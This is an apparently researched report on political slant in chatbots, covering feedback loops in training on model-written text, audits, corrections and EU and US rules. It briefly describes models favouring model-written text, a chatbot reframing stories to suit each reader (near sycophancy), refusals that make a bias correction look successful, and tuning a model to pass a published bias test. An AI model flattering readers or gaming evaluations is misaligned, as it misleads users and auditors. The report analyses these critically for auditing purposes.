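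Suzgun and colleagues found that chatbots used substantially different pools of sources for the same news questions. This may make their factual errors less correlated, but it doesn't guarantee different slants, since two chatbots can cite different outlets that lean the same way.

None of these studies measured the correlation between the political slants of different chatbots' answers, which is the correlation that matters most here. An auditor could measure it by sending the same 200 questions to several chatbots, scoring the slant of each answer and correlating the scores. The correlation would show whether the chatbots' slants vary together from question to question, and the average scores would show any constant slant they share.

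### A population estimate

To estimate the effect on a whole population, multiply three numbers:

average shift = share of adults exposed × immediate shift × share of the shift that lasts

If 10% of adults are exposed, their opinions move by 2 points on a 100-point scale, and half of that shift lasts, the average lasting shift across all adults is 0.10 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.1 points. If the scale measures the chance of voting for a candidate, this moves one vote in 1,000 and changes the margin between two candidates by 0.2 percentage points, which would change the result of few elections.

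The next table changes one input at a time. The ranges for exposure and immediate shift come from the surveys and trials described earlier.

| Input | Starting value | Range | Resulting average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults exposed | 10% | 8–15% | 0.08–0.15 points |
| Immediate shift | 2 points | 0–2.3 points | 0–0.12 points |
| Share that lasts | 50% | 0–100% | 0–0.2 points |

The least certain input is the share of the effect that lasts. None of the trials of unprompted slant shows how long the effect persists, so the range for this input runs from 0 to 100 percent. Surveying participants again a month after such a trial would therefore improve the estimate more than another survey of chatbot use would.

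Exposure would be much higher if it included AI summaries in search results. In the Reuters Institute's nine countries, 57% of people had seen or engaged with these summaries in the past week. If a summary were as influential as a five-exchange conversation about the candidates, the average shift would be 0.57 points, but a summary is unlikely to be that influential.

The effects of repeated exposure could also add up. Minici and colleagues estimate that 1.3–5% of requests to chatbots are for news, so someone who sends ten messages a day asks about the news roughly one to four times a week. Suppose one conversation a month shifts such a user by 2 points, and half of the accumulated shift fades before the next. The lasting shift would level off at 2 points instead of 1, and the population average at 0.2 points. But this calculation assumes the tenth conversation is as persuasive as the first.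 In the field experiment on basic income, eight weeks of deliberate persuasion moved opinions by only about one point, so an unintended lean probably has a smaller effect.

### How a lean could feed back into training

A lean can also grow without changing any reader's mind. People publish text that models wrote, developers collect it from the web, and the next models learn from it. If each model leans further than its training text, the lean could increase with every round. A simple recursion shows when this would matter:

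b(t + 1) = (1 − f) × b(0) + f × k × b(t)

Here b(0) is the lean of human-written text, b(t) is the lean of the training text after t rounds, and f is the share of that text written by models. The gain, k, is the lean of a model's output divided by the lean of the text it learned from. In the earlier example of preference tuning, where the model and the raters both split 60/40, k would be about 1.9, but it would be 1 if the raters were evenly split.

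If f × k is below 1, the lean settles at b(0) × (1 − f) ÷ (1 − f × k). The table shows this value for k = 1.5, as a multiple of the original lean.

| Share written by models | After 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f = 0.2 | 1.10 | 1.14 | 1.14 | 1.14 |
| f = 0.6 | 1.30 | 1.81 | 2.95 | 4.00 |

Suppose 55% of the political text that people write leans left, which is 5 points above an even split. At f = 0.2, the left-leaning share of the training text would settle at 55.7%. At f = 0.6, it would eventually reach 70%, but would be only about 65% after ten generations of models. The lean never changes if k is exactly 1, whatever the share of model-written text, and it shrinks if k is below 1.

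This is an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes k stays constant and all models lean the same way. If models leaned in different directions, much of the slant in their combined text would cancel out.

It also leaves out data cleaning. Suppose 60% of the collected text comes from models, and a developer's filter removes 80% of that model-written text and none of the human text. The model-written share falls to 0.12 ÷ 0.52 = 23%, and the final lean drops from 4 times the original to 1.18 times. A filter that removes only half of the model-written text lowers it to 1.6 times. Real filters make mistakes, however, and one that discards more human text from one political side changes b(0). Developers also add model-written text on purpose, especially in later training, which raises f.

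Researchers have measured the spread of model-written text on the web, but they have seen a political lean grow over repeated rounds of training only in small-scale simulations of this cycle. None of the studies below observed the whole cycle in commercial models.

### How much text comes from models

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million web pages collected between 2019 and August 2026. After correcting for detection errors, they estimate that 24% of pages now contain text that AI wrote or edited. Since January 2025, the share has risen by 8.1 percentage points a year, and at that pace it would reach 60% in early 2031.

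That 24% differs from f because a page with one AI-edited paragraph counts in full and developers don't use all pages equally. The share was 27.5% on the least connected sites but 11.6% on the most connected ones, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive. A developer who favours well-connected sites will therefore collect less model-written text.

Newspapers also publish AI-generated text. Russell and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran a detector on 186,000 articles from 1,500 American newspapers and classified about 9% as partly or fully AI-generated. These articles were more common in small local outlets. In the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal, opinion pieces, where a political lean is most likely, were 6.4 times as likely as news articles to contain AI-generated text. The researchers checked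 200 flagged articles by hand and found that 94% of the publishers had not disclosed the use of AI, so a developer can't rely on labels to filter out this text.

Model-written pages can also affect answers immediately, through retrieval. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, sent 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity through their ordinary user interfaces. A detector classified about 16% of the cited sources as AI-generated. The audit doesn't show whether those pages were slanted, or whether a human-written page would have led to a different answer.

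### Whether search systems and models favour it

If search systems rank model-written pages above equivalent human-written ones, those pages will influence answers more than their number suggests. Earlier research found such a preference in *neural retrievers*, search models that match a question to pages by meaning rather than by shared words. In *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, Xion and Nejdl (2026) tested whether this preference was inherent. They mixed human-written scientific abstracts with versions that Llama 2 had reworded, then searched the combined collection.

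Before training on examples of relevant results, a retriever called Contriever ranked the correct human-written abstract first for 27.7% of queries and the model-reworded version first for 22.7%. After training on MS MARCO, a standard set of search queries and relevant passages, the figures were 24.0% and 31.0%. Other retrievers without such training had mixed preferences, but training on MS MARCO consistently favoured model-written text.

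A possible reason is that relevant passages in such training data tend to share superficial features with model-written text. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) argues that retrievers learn to use these features as a shortcut. If so, developers could reduce the preference with better training data. The experiments used open retrievers, so they don't show how Google or Bing ranks model-written pages.

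Chatbots may add a preference when they choose among the results. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, asked models including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to choose between consumer products, academic papers or films, with one option described by a person and the other by a model. The models consistently tended to choose the option described by a model. Some of those descriptions may have been clearer, and the experiment didn't include news. A preference for model-written text wouldn't favour left or right unless that text already leaned one way.

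### Whether retraining increases a political lean

In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2, a small 2019 model, on 1,518 American news articles split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. They had it write a new set of articles, trained the next version only on those, and repeated the process ten times. A classifier labelled 53.7% of the first version's articles right-leaning. The share peaked at 67.6% after six rounds and then levelled off.

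Compared with the balanced share of one-third, the right-leaning excess grew from 20 to 34 points, or by about 9% per round. If k were 1.09 in the recursion, the lean would settle at only 1.16 times its original level, even at f = 0.6. The experiment may also overstate the growth because GPT-2 always generated its most likely next word, which can amplify a lean. Keeping some of the original articles in each round largely prevented the growth when the starting set was balanced, but not when it consisted only of centrist articles.

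The direction of the effect can also vary. *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025) repeatedly trained models on their own political tweets, starting from tweets by American senators. A moderate left lean grew, a moderate right lean reversed and extreme leans on either side shrank, so no single value of k can describe all of these results.

Larger and newer models mostly show no growth. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models traits such as a mystical, effusive tone or pessimism about Nvidia's shares, then trained successive versions on documents the previous version had written. The trait grew by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in only 12 of 270 trials, and in most of those the text also became less coherent. The researchers did not count smaller increases, so they would have missed a small, steady gain.

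Preference tuning made the traits grow much more reliably. Each round started from the previous round's model and rewarded that model's answers over the original model's. When the researchers restarted from the original model each round, the growth mostly disappeared. The setup assumes that users always prefer the newer model's answers, so it shows what could happen if they did. None of the traits was a left or right political lean.

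A bias can also grow before a model's general performance falls. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) reports that when models were trained on model-written text over successive rounds, a fairness gap in their predictions of people's occupations generally widened before their scores on a general knowledge test dropped significantly. The gap stayed roughly level when the training text was human-written. A developer who tracks only general ability could therefore miss the growing bias.

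### Feedback between people and models

People can be part of the loop too. A chatbot can learn from its users' opinions, repeat them with apparent authority, and then learn from users who have become more confident in them. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) call the result *lock-in* when a belief becomes dominant and hard to change.

In their mathematical model, each user makes independent observations of some quantity, and a chatbot combines the users' beliefs and reports the result back. Users treat the report as new evidence although it already contains their own beliefs, so they count the same evidence twice. The group never settles on the truth if:

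number of users × chatbot's trust in each user × users' trust in the chatbot > 1

Trust here is the weight given to someone else's belief, where 1 means taking its stated certainty at face value. With 100 users, any trust above 0.1 on both sides is enough to meet the condition. A chatbot's trust in each user would probably shrink as the number of users grew, so the condition may be harder to meet with millions of users than it looks. The model also leaves out fact-checking and anything the chatbot learns from other sources.

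Qiu and colleagues then simulated 100 users who repeatedly consulted an authority on four controversial topics. On every topic, opinions converged near one extreme. But GPT-4.1 Nano played both the users and the authority, so the convergence may reflect that model's tendencies rather than how people behave.

Evidence from real users is mixed. In 837,989 ChatGPT conversations, the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages turned downward at each of three dates when the site switched model versions. Over the whole period, however, variety fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. In an analysis that followed the most active users individually, all six measures of variety fell after the switches, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. People may also have used the new versions for different tasks, which would change their messages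 without changing their beliefs.

Spiro looked for an effect on beliefs more directly, using 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Human forecasts moved towards the answers that language models later gave, but they also moved towards the truth. After accounting for that, Spiro found no significant influence from the models. The site's combined forecasts were much more accurate than the models', so its users had little reason to defer to them. The test also had only a 23% chance of detecting an influence as small as the one Spiro estimated. Spiro calculated that a reliable test would need about 500 such questions.

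## Correcting a bias and checking the correction

When an audit finds that a chatbot leans left on taxes, the developer can try to correct it at any stage, from the training text to the layout of the answer. A fix at the wrong stage can hide the lean without removing it. For example, if the lean comes from the pages the chatbot retrieves, more tuning may only train the model to give those pages less weight. The first step is therefore to find the cause by changing one stage at a time.

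| What the audit finds | Likely cause | Remedy to try first |
|---|---|---|
| The base model already leans the same way | Training text | Add or remove documents |
| The lean grows between the base model and the tuned one | Example conversations or preference data | Change the examples or ratings |
| The app leans but the API doesn't, with search and memory off in both | System instructions | Rewrite the instructions |
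| The lean disappears when search is off | Source selection | Change which pages reach the model |
| The answers lean even when the auditor supplies balanced pages | Synthesis | Change the form of the answer |

Outsiders usually can't make the first two comparisons for a commercial chatbot, because companies rarely release the base model. Several causes can also operate at once.

### Changing the training text or the ratings

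To correct a bias, a developer can add training documents, remove them or show the model some of them less often. The experiment with two encyclopedias showed that different text can change a model's lean. But removing text also removes knowledge. Ceron and colleagues found that left-leaning documents deal more with renewable energy, so a developer who deleted half of them to balance the politics might get a model that knows less about solar power.

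Adding text from neglected countries often helps less than one might expect. Kerche and colleagues review research on models trained in many languages. When asked in Chinese what colour a wedding dress is, these models often answered white, although the traditional colour in China is red. Models also mentioned American people, places and events more than those of any other country, even when the question wasn't in English.

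Correcting a lean through preference data requires raters who lean the other way, because under the formula given earlier, evenly split raters leave it unchanged. At β = 1, raters who prefer right-leaning answers 60% of the time exactly cancel a 60% left lean. At β = 0.5, the same ratings would make the model lean right 60% of the time, and canceling the left lean would instead require raters who prefer right-leaning answers about 55% of the time.

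A developer can avoid this calculation by rewarding balanced answers directly, but the model may then present a settled fact as if it had two sides. Tuning a model against its existing lean can also be harder than strengthening that lean, as Bhatia and colleagues found when they rewarded opposition to immigration.

### Changing the system instructions

New system instructions are the easiest remedy to apply because they require no retraining, and Hall and his co-authors found that instructions to be neutral can raise users' trust. Instructions may do less to change which sources a model chooses, since Khan and colleagues achieved little by telling models to ignore an outlet's name.

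An instruction such as "present both sides" can cause false balance. It also doesn't change the underlying model, so the bias can return in any other product that uses the model with different instructions.

### Changing the sources

If the bias comes from retrieval, the developer can exclude unreliable sites, favour local ones or search in the user's language. NewsGuard has rated more than 36,000 sites and offers a chatbot that answers only from the roughly 12,000 the company rates as generally reliable. This should keep out many partisan sites that pose as local newspapers. But it also excludes every unrated site, and the range of views depends on the raters.

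More local pages can also have side effects. Kerche and colleagues cite a test in which web search made Gemini slightly more accurate on cultural knowledge but also more likely to pick stereotyped answers. In another test they cite, models answered 57.6% of specific questions correctly when working from documents in several languages, and 61.6% when the researchers first translated the documents into English.

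### Changing the form of the answer

A developer can also change what the answer shows without changing the model or its sources. An answer about tariffs could include several views, the source of each claim and the points on which economists disagree.

Presenting several views can create false balance, and showing sources helps only if readers know who runs them. Novaknown describes two sites that covered Alaska's Senate race, The Alaska Independent and The Alaska Navigator. A local newspaper traced the first to American Independent Media and the second to the Republican-aligned group One Nation, but readers could not tell this from the sites' names.

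A chatbot can express uncertainty in a biased way. Suppose it adds "experts disagree" to 60% of the right's claims but 20% of the left's, although the evidence for both is equally strong. Each caveat may be defensible, but together they make the right's case look weaker.

### When softer wording worked only on simulated readers

Another remedy is to have a model rewrite slanted text. In an early test, GPT-4o mini's bias judgments matched people's on 92.5% of paragraphs, and people judged its revised versions less biased. In another test, chatbots asked to remove bias often introduced factual errors and changed the meaning. Feroz and Kunst (2026) cite both tests in *Can AI Debias the News?* and then ask whether such rewriting changes how much readers trust the text.

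The researchers took ten opinion headlines, with their one-line descriptions, from the left-leaning American outlet MSNBC. A separate group of conservatives had trusted these ten least out of 20. In the first experiment, OpenAI's o3-mini replaced charged words with milder ones, such as changing Trump's "attack" on the Civil Rights Act to "criticism". Then 176 conservatives each rated all ten headlines, seeing a random selection in the new version and the rest in the original.

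The second experiment used the same headlines but let the model rephrase whole sentences in "a conservative communication style". For example, the model replaced the original's description of the order as a license to discriminate with a statement that critics viewed it as permitting discrimination. The participants were 176 conservatives and 172 liberals. For both experiments, the researchers also used language models to simulate the participants, giving each simulated reader a real participant's age, sex, race and attitudes.

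The table shows how much the new versions raised trust on a seven-point scale.

| Change and readers | People | Simulated by o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Milder words, conservatives | +0.05* | +0.27 |
| Reframing, conservatives | +0.37 | +0.54 |
| Reframing, liberals | +0.16 | +0.10 |

\* Could be due to chance.

Milder wording had no detectable effect on people's trust, their openness to the article's view, or how biased they found the article. In tests with simulated readers, all three measures improved for each of the six models used. A developer who tested only on simulated readers would have adopted a change with no detectable benefit for people.

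Reframing worked on people, though the gain was modest. Three of the six models wrongly predicted that it would backfire among liberals. All six predicted a stronger effect on people who identified strongly with their political side, but the researchers did not find this in the real participants. The effect was strongest among people with little trust in the media.

Side-by-side comparisons can also mislead. When another 100 conservatives saw both versions of each headline together, they rated the milder one as slightly less biased, at 59.4 versus 63.1 on a 100-point scale. People who saw only one version, as readers normally do, did not respond to the milder wording. An auditor who asks raters to compare old and new answers could similarly overestimate how much a correction affects readers.

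Conservatives who compared the original and reframed headlines said in 38.1% of their judgements that a factual claim had changed, compared with 24.0% for headlines rewritten with milder words, even though the model was instructed not to add or delete facts. Attributing a claim to critics is arguably such a change. Higher trust doesn't prove that the reframed headlines were less biased, because the model was instructed to use a conservative style rather than a neutral one. A chatbot that reframed every story to suit its reader would come close to sycophancy. The study also used only ten headlines from one liberal outlet, so it doesn't show how liberals would respond to reframed conservative headlines.

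### Source ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini

On 12 May, NewsGuard (2026) announced that its reliability ratings would appear beside the sources in ChatGPT's and Gemini's answers through a browser extension. OpenAI and Google did not add the ratings themselves, so users have to install the extension, which costs $4.95 a month. For example, when ChatGPT cited the Russian state news agency TASS in an answer about Ukrainian border crossings, the extension showed TASS's score of 15 out of 100.

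The announcement reports no test of whether the ratings change what people believe or which links they open. It does report that leading chatbots repeated false claims 28.79% of the time when asked about controversial news topics, which is evidence of the problem but doesn't show whether the ratings help. The extension adds a label to a finished answer, so it can't change which sources the chatbot used or what it emphasised. Reliable outlets can also be slanted, which a reliability score won't show.

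People who pay for ratings are probably more careful readers, so comparing subscribers with everyone else would exaggerate the effect of the ratings. A better test would give the extension to a random half of a group of chatbot users, then ask the whole group whether they believe claims from both reliable and unreliable sources. If the ratings work, people with the extension should believe fewer false claims without losing trust in true ones.

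### How to retest

A retest should put the same questions to the old and new versions at about the same time and score all the answers the same way. If slant runs from −1 to +1 and the change in slant varies between topics with a standard deviation of 0.4, the auditor needs about 7.84 × 0.4² ÷ 0.1², or 125 topics, to have an 80% chance of detecting an average change of 0.1.

Some of the retest topics should be *held-out topics*, which the developer has not seen. The auditor also shouldn't retest only the topics that looked worst the first time, because some of them looked bad by chance. Suppose a chatbot's true lean is 0.1 on each of 100 topics, and measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.2. The ten worst topics will average about 0.45 in the first audit. In a second audit, the same ten will average about 0.1, even if the developer has changed nothing.

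At least one scorer should be one that the developer did not use to train the chatbot. If a developer used a judge model to reward balanced answers, the chatbot has learned to produce answers that the judge scores as balanced, including those it scores wrongly. The auditor should add a judge model from another company and people from both political sides. A final check should measure the effect on readers who see only one version, given what happened with the headlines.

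The retest should also cover languages the developer did not use for the correction, because tuning that carries over between Western languages may not carry over to Hindi or Swahili. When the correction is to the chatbot's sources, the auditor should repeat Kerche and colleagues' comparison with search engines, because the news may have changed since the first audit.

Checking accuracy takes a larger sample than auditors often use. If both versions answer about 90% of factual questions correctly, and each gets a different set of 200 questions, the margin of error on the difference is about 6 points. Auditors could then find "no significant loss" even if accuracy had fallen by 5 points. Narrowing the margin to 2 points takes about 1,730 questions per version, or usually fewer if both versions get the same questions.

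Refusals can make a correction look successful when no answer has improved. In this invented example, each version gets the same 1,000 questions.

| | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Neutral | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 300 | 200 | 500 | 0 |
| New version | 200 | 200 | 500 | 100 |

The share of slanted answers that lean left falls from 60% to 50%, but only because the new version refuses 100 questions that the old version answered with a left lean.

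### How a developer can pass a known test

A published test is easy to repeat, but also easy to train for. Anthropic's test of paired requests, for example, is available to any developer. Hickok warns in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (2026) that companies can tune their models to do well on popular benchmarks while problems remain in real use.

Suppose a developer trains a chatbot on the 100 topics in a published test, and those topics make up 10% of users' political questions. The chatbot's lean here is the difference between the share of its answers that lean left and the share that lean right.

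| Questions | Lean before | Lean after |
|---|---|---|
| Published topics | 20 points | 2 points |
| All other topics | 20 points | 18 points |
| Everything users ask | 20 points | 16.4 points |

The test score improves by 90%, but the lean in what users read falls by only 18%. An auditor who tested the system on held-out topics would see the difference at once.

Retesting on new topics won't reveal every such failure. A model trained on paired requests may learn to write two equally long essays on any subject and still favour one side when someone asks how the tariffs have affected the country. A developer could also correct the API, which most auditors test, and leave the app unchanged. The retest should therefore include plain questions as well as paired requests, and some answers from real accounts.

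### Who can require an audit in the European Union

Anyone can question a chatbot and score its answers. But for most commercial chatbots, only the company can see the training data, the full list of retrieved pages and what users ask. Outsiders need the company's cooperation, or a law that gives them access, to see this information.

The EU's Digital Services Act sets extra duties for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*).

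Article 34 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires such a company to assess the *systemic risks* of its service, including its algorithms, at least once a year and before launching features likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The Commission's list of risks includes harm to fundamental rights and to electoral processes. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out that Article 34 also names media pluralism, so OpenAI should assess how its choice of sources affects publishers' visibility. The company must then reduce the risks it finds and undergo independent audits.

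Under Article 40, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, a national regulator can require a company to give data to *vetted researchers*, who must meet conditions set out in the law. They may use the data only to study systemic risks and the measures against them. A vetted researcher could ask for the pages that ChatGPT retrieved but did not cite, which would fill a gap in most audits of sources. Researchers without vetting have a right to data that is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface, but this may give them little to study, since most conversations are private.

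Campaigners and regulators have used the law against Google's AI summaries. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch requested data on how AI Overviews affect traffic to other websites. Acting on a complaint from newspaper publishers, Italy's communications regulator asked the European Commission in April 2026 to investigate AI Overviews and AI Mode, according to Reuters' *Italy’s media regulator asks EU to investigate Google AI search tools* (2026). Both cases mainly concern publishers and media pluralism, not left or right slant.

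It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, describes it as covering ChatGPT's retrieval function but not its chat function. If so, an answer about tariffs would fall under the rules when ChatGPT searches the web but perhaps not when it answers from its training. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could still count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI has to assess. They report that ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, who are only some of ChatGPT's users there.

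A more basic objection is that companies assess themselves against vague standards. Griffin (2025), in *Governing platforms through corporate risk management*, calls the values that the law protects vaguely defined and contestable. A company could therefore choose whichever baseline makes its chatbot look best. Giving researchers access to data is the best safeguard, because they can then check the chatbot's answers against a different baseline.

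### US rules on the AI that government buys

The American approach works through government contracts. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets two principles for language models that federal agencies buy. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and admit uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires them to be nonpartisan tools that don't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

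The ban on intentional bias doesn't cover latent bias, so an agency that found a latent bias would have to rely on the broader demand for neutral tools.

In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), Russell Vought, the White House budget director, told agencies how to apply the order. Every new contract for a language model must include terms on the two principles. Vendors must supply an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model and its risks, guidance for users and a way to report biased answers. An agency can terminate the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation.

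If an agency wants more, it can ask for the system instructions or the results of bias tests, such as tests that use paired prompts on political topics. It can also ask what a vendor changed to comply with another government's rules. For example, OpenAI might have to tell an American agency what it altered for the EU. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their policies, and the guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

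The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, has since written a standard AI clause for contracts. According to PubKGroup (2026), a draft open for comment until August 2026 required truthfulness and political neutrality and gave the government the right to evaluate models and demand fixes. Will reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns* (2026) that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the revised draft, which critics faulted partly for its "unbiased AI principles".

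The GSA issued the clause around the start of October, before formal rulemaking and with some changes based on the public comments, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). The clause took effect on 19 October, according to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026). Later that month, the Pentagon issued its own guidance on buying AI in line with the two principles (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

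One objection is that the government has defined neutrality politically. An earlier draft of the GSA clause named diversity, equity and inclusion as an "ideological dogma" that AI systems may not favour, according to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA’s New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026). To treat both sides equally, a rule that names a dogma associated with one side should also name one associated with the other.

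Hickok, whose organisation campaigns for stricter AI purchasing rules, objects that the guidance relies on vendors' tests of their own models and doesn't require an independent evaluation. I agree that this is a serious gap, and the guidance lists bias tests only as optional requests. But she goes too far in saying that language models can't establish facts at all, since the leading chatbots with web search correctly answered about nine in ten ordinary questions about the day's news.

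Existing contracts are another gap, because agencies only have to add the new terms to them "to the extent practicable", or before extending them. Hickok notes that xAI's 18-month contract for Grok, signed in September 2025, could run until March 2027 without the new terms. Her organisation and others had warned the budget office that Grok was neither objective nor neutral, but the government kept expanding its use.

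The rules also apply only to what the government buys. Companies can supply agencies with separate versions of their models, and Hickok points out that the public can't see those versions or their test results. An agency's test result is therefore weak evidence about the chatbot that voters use.
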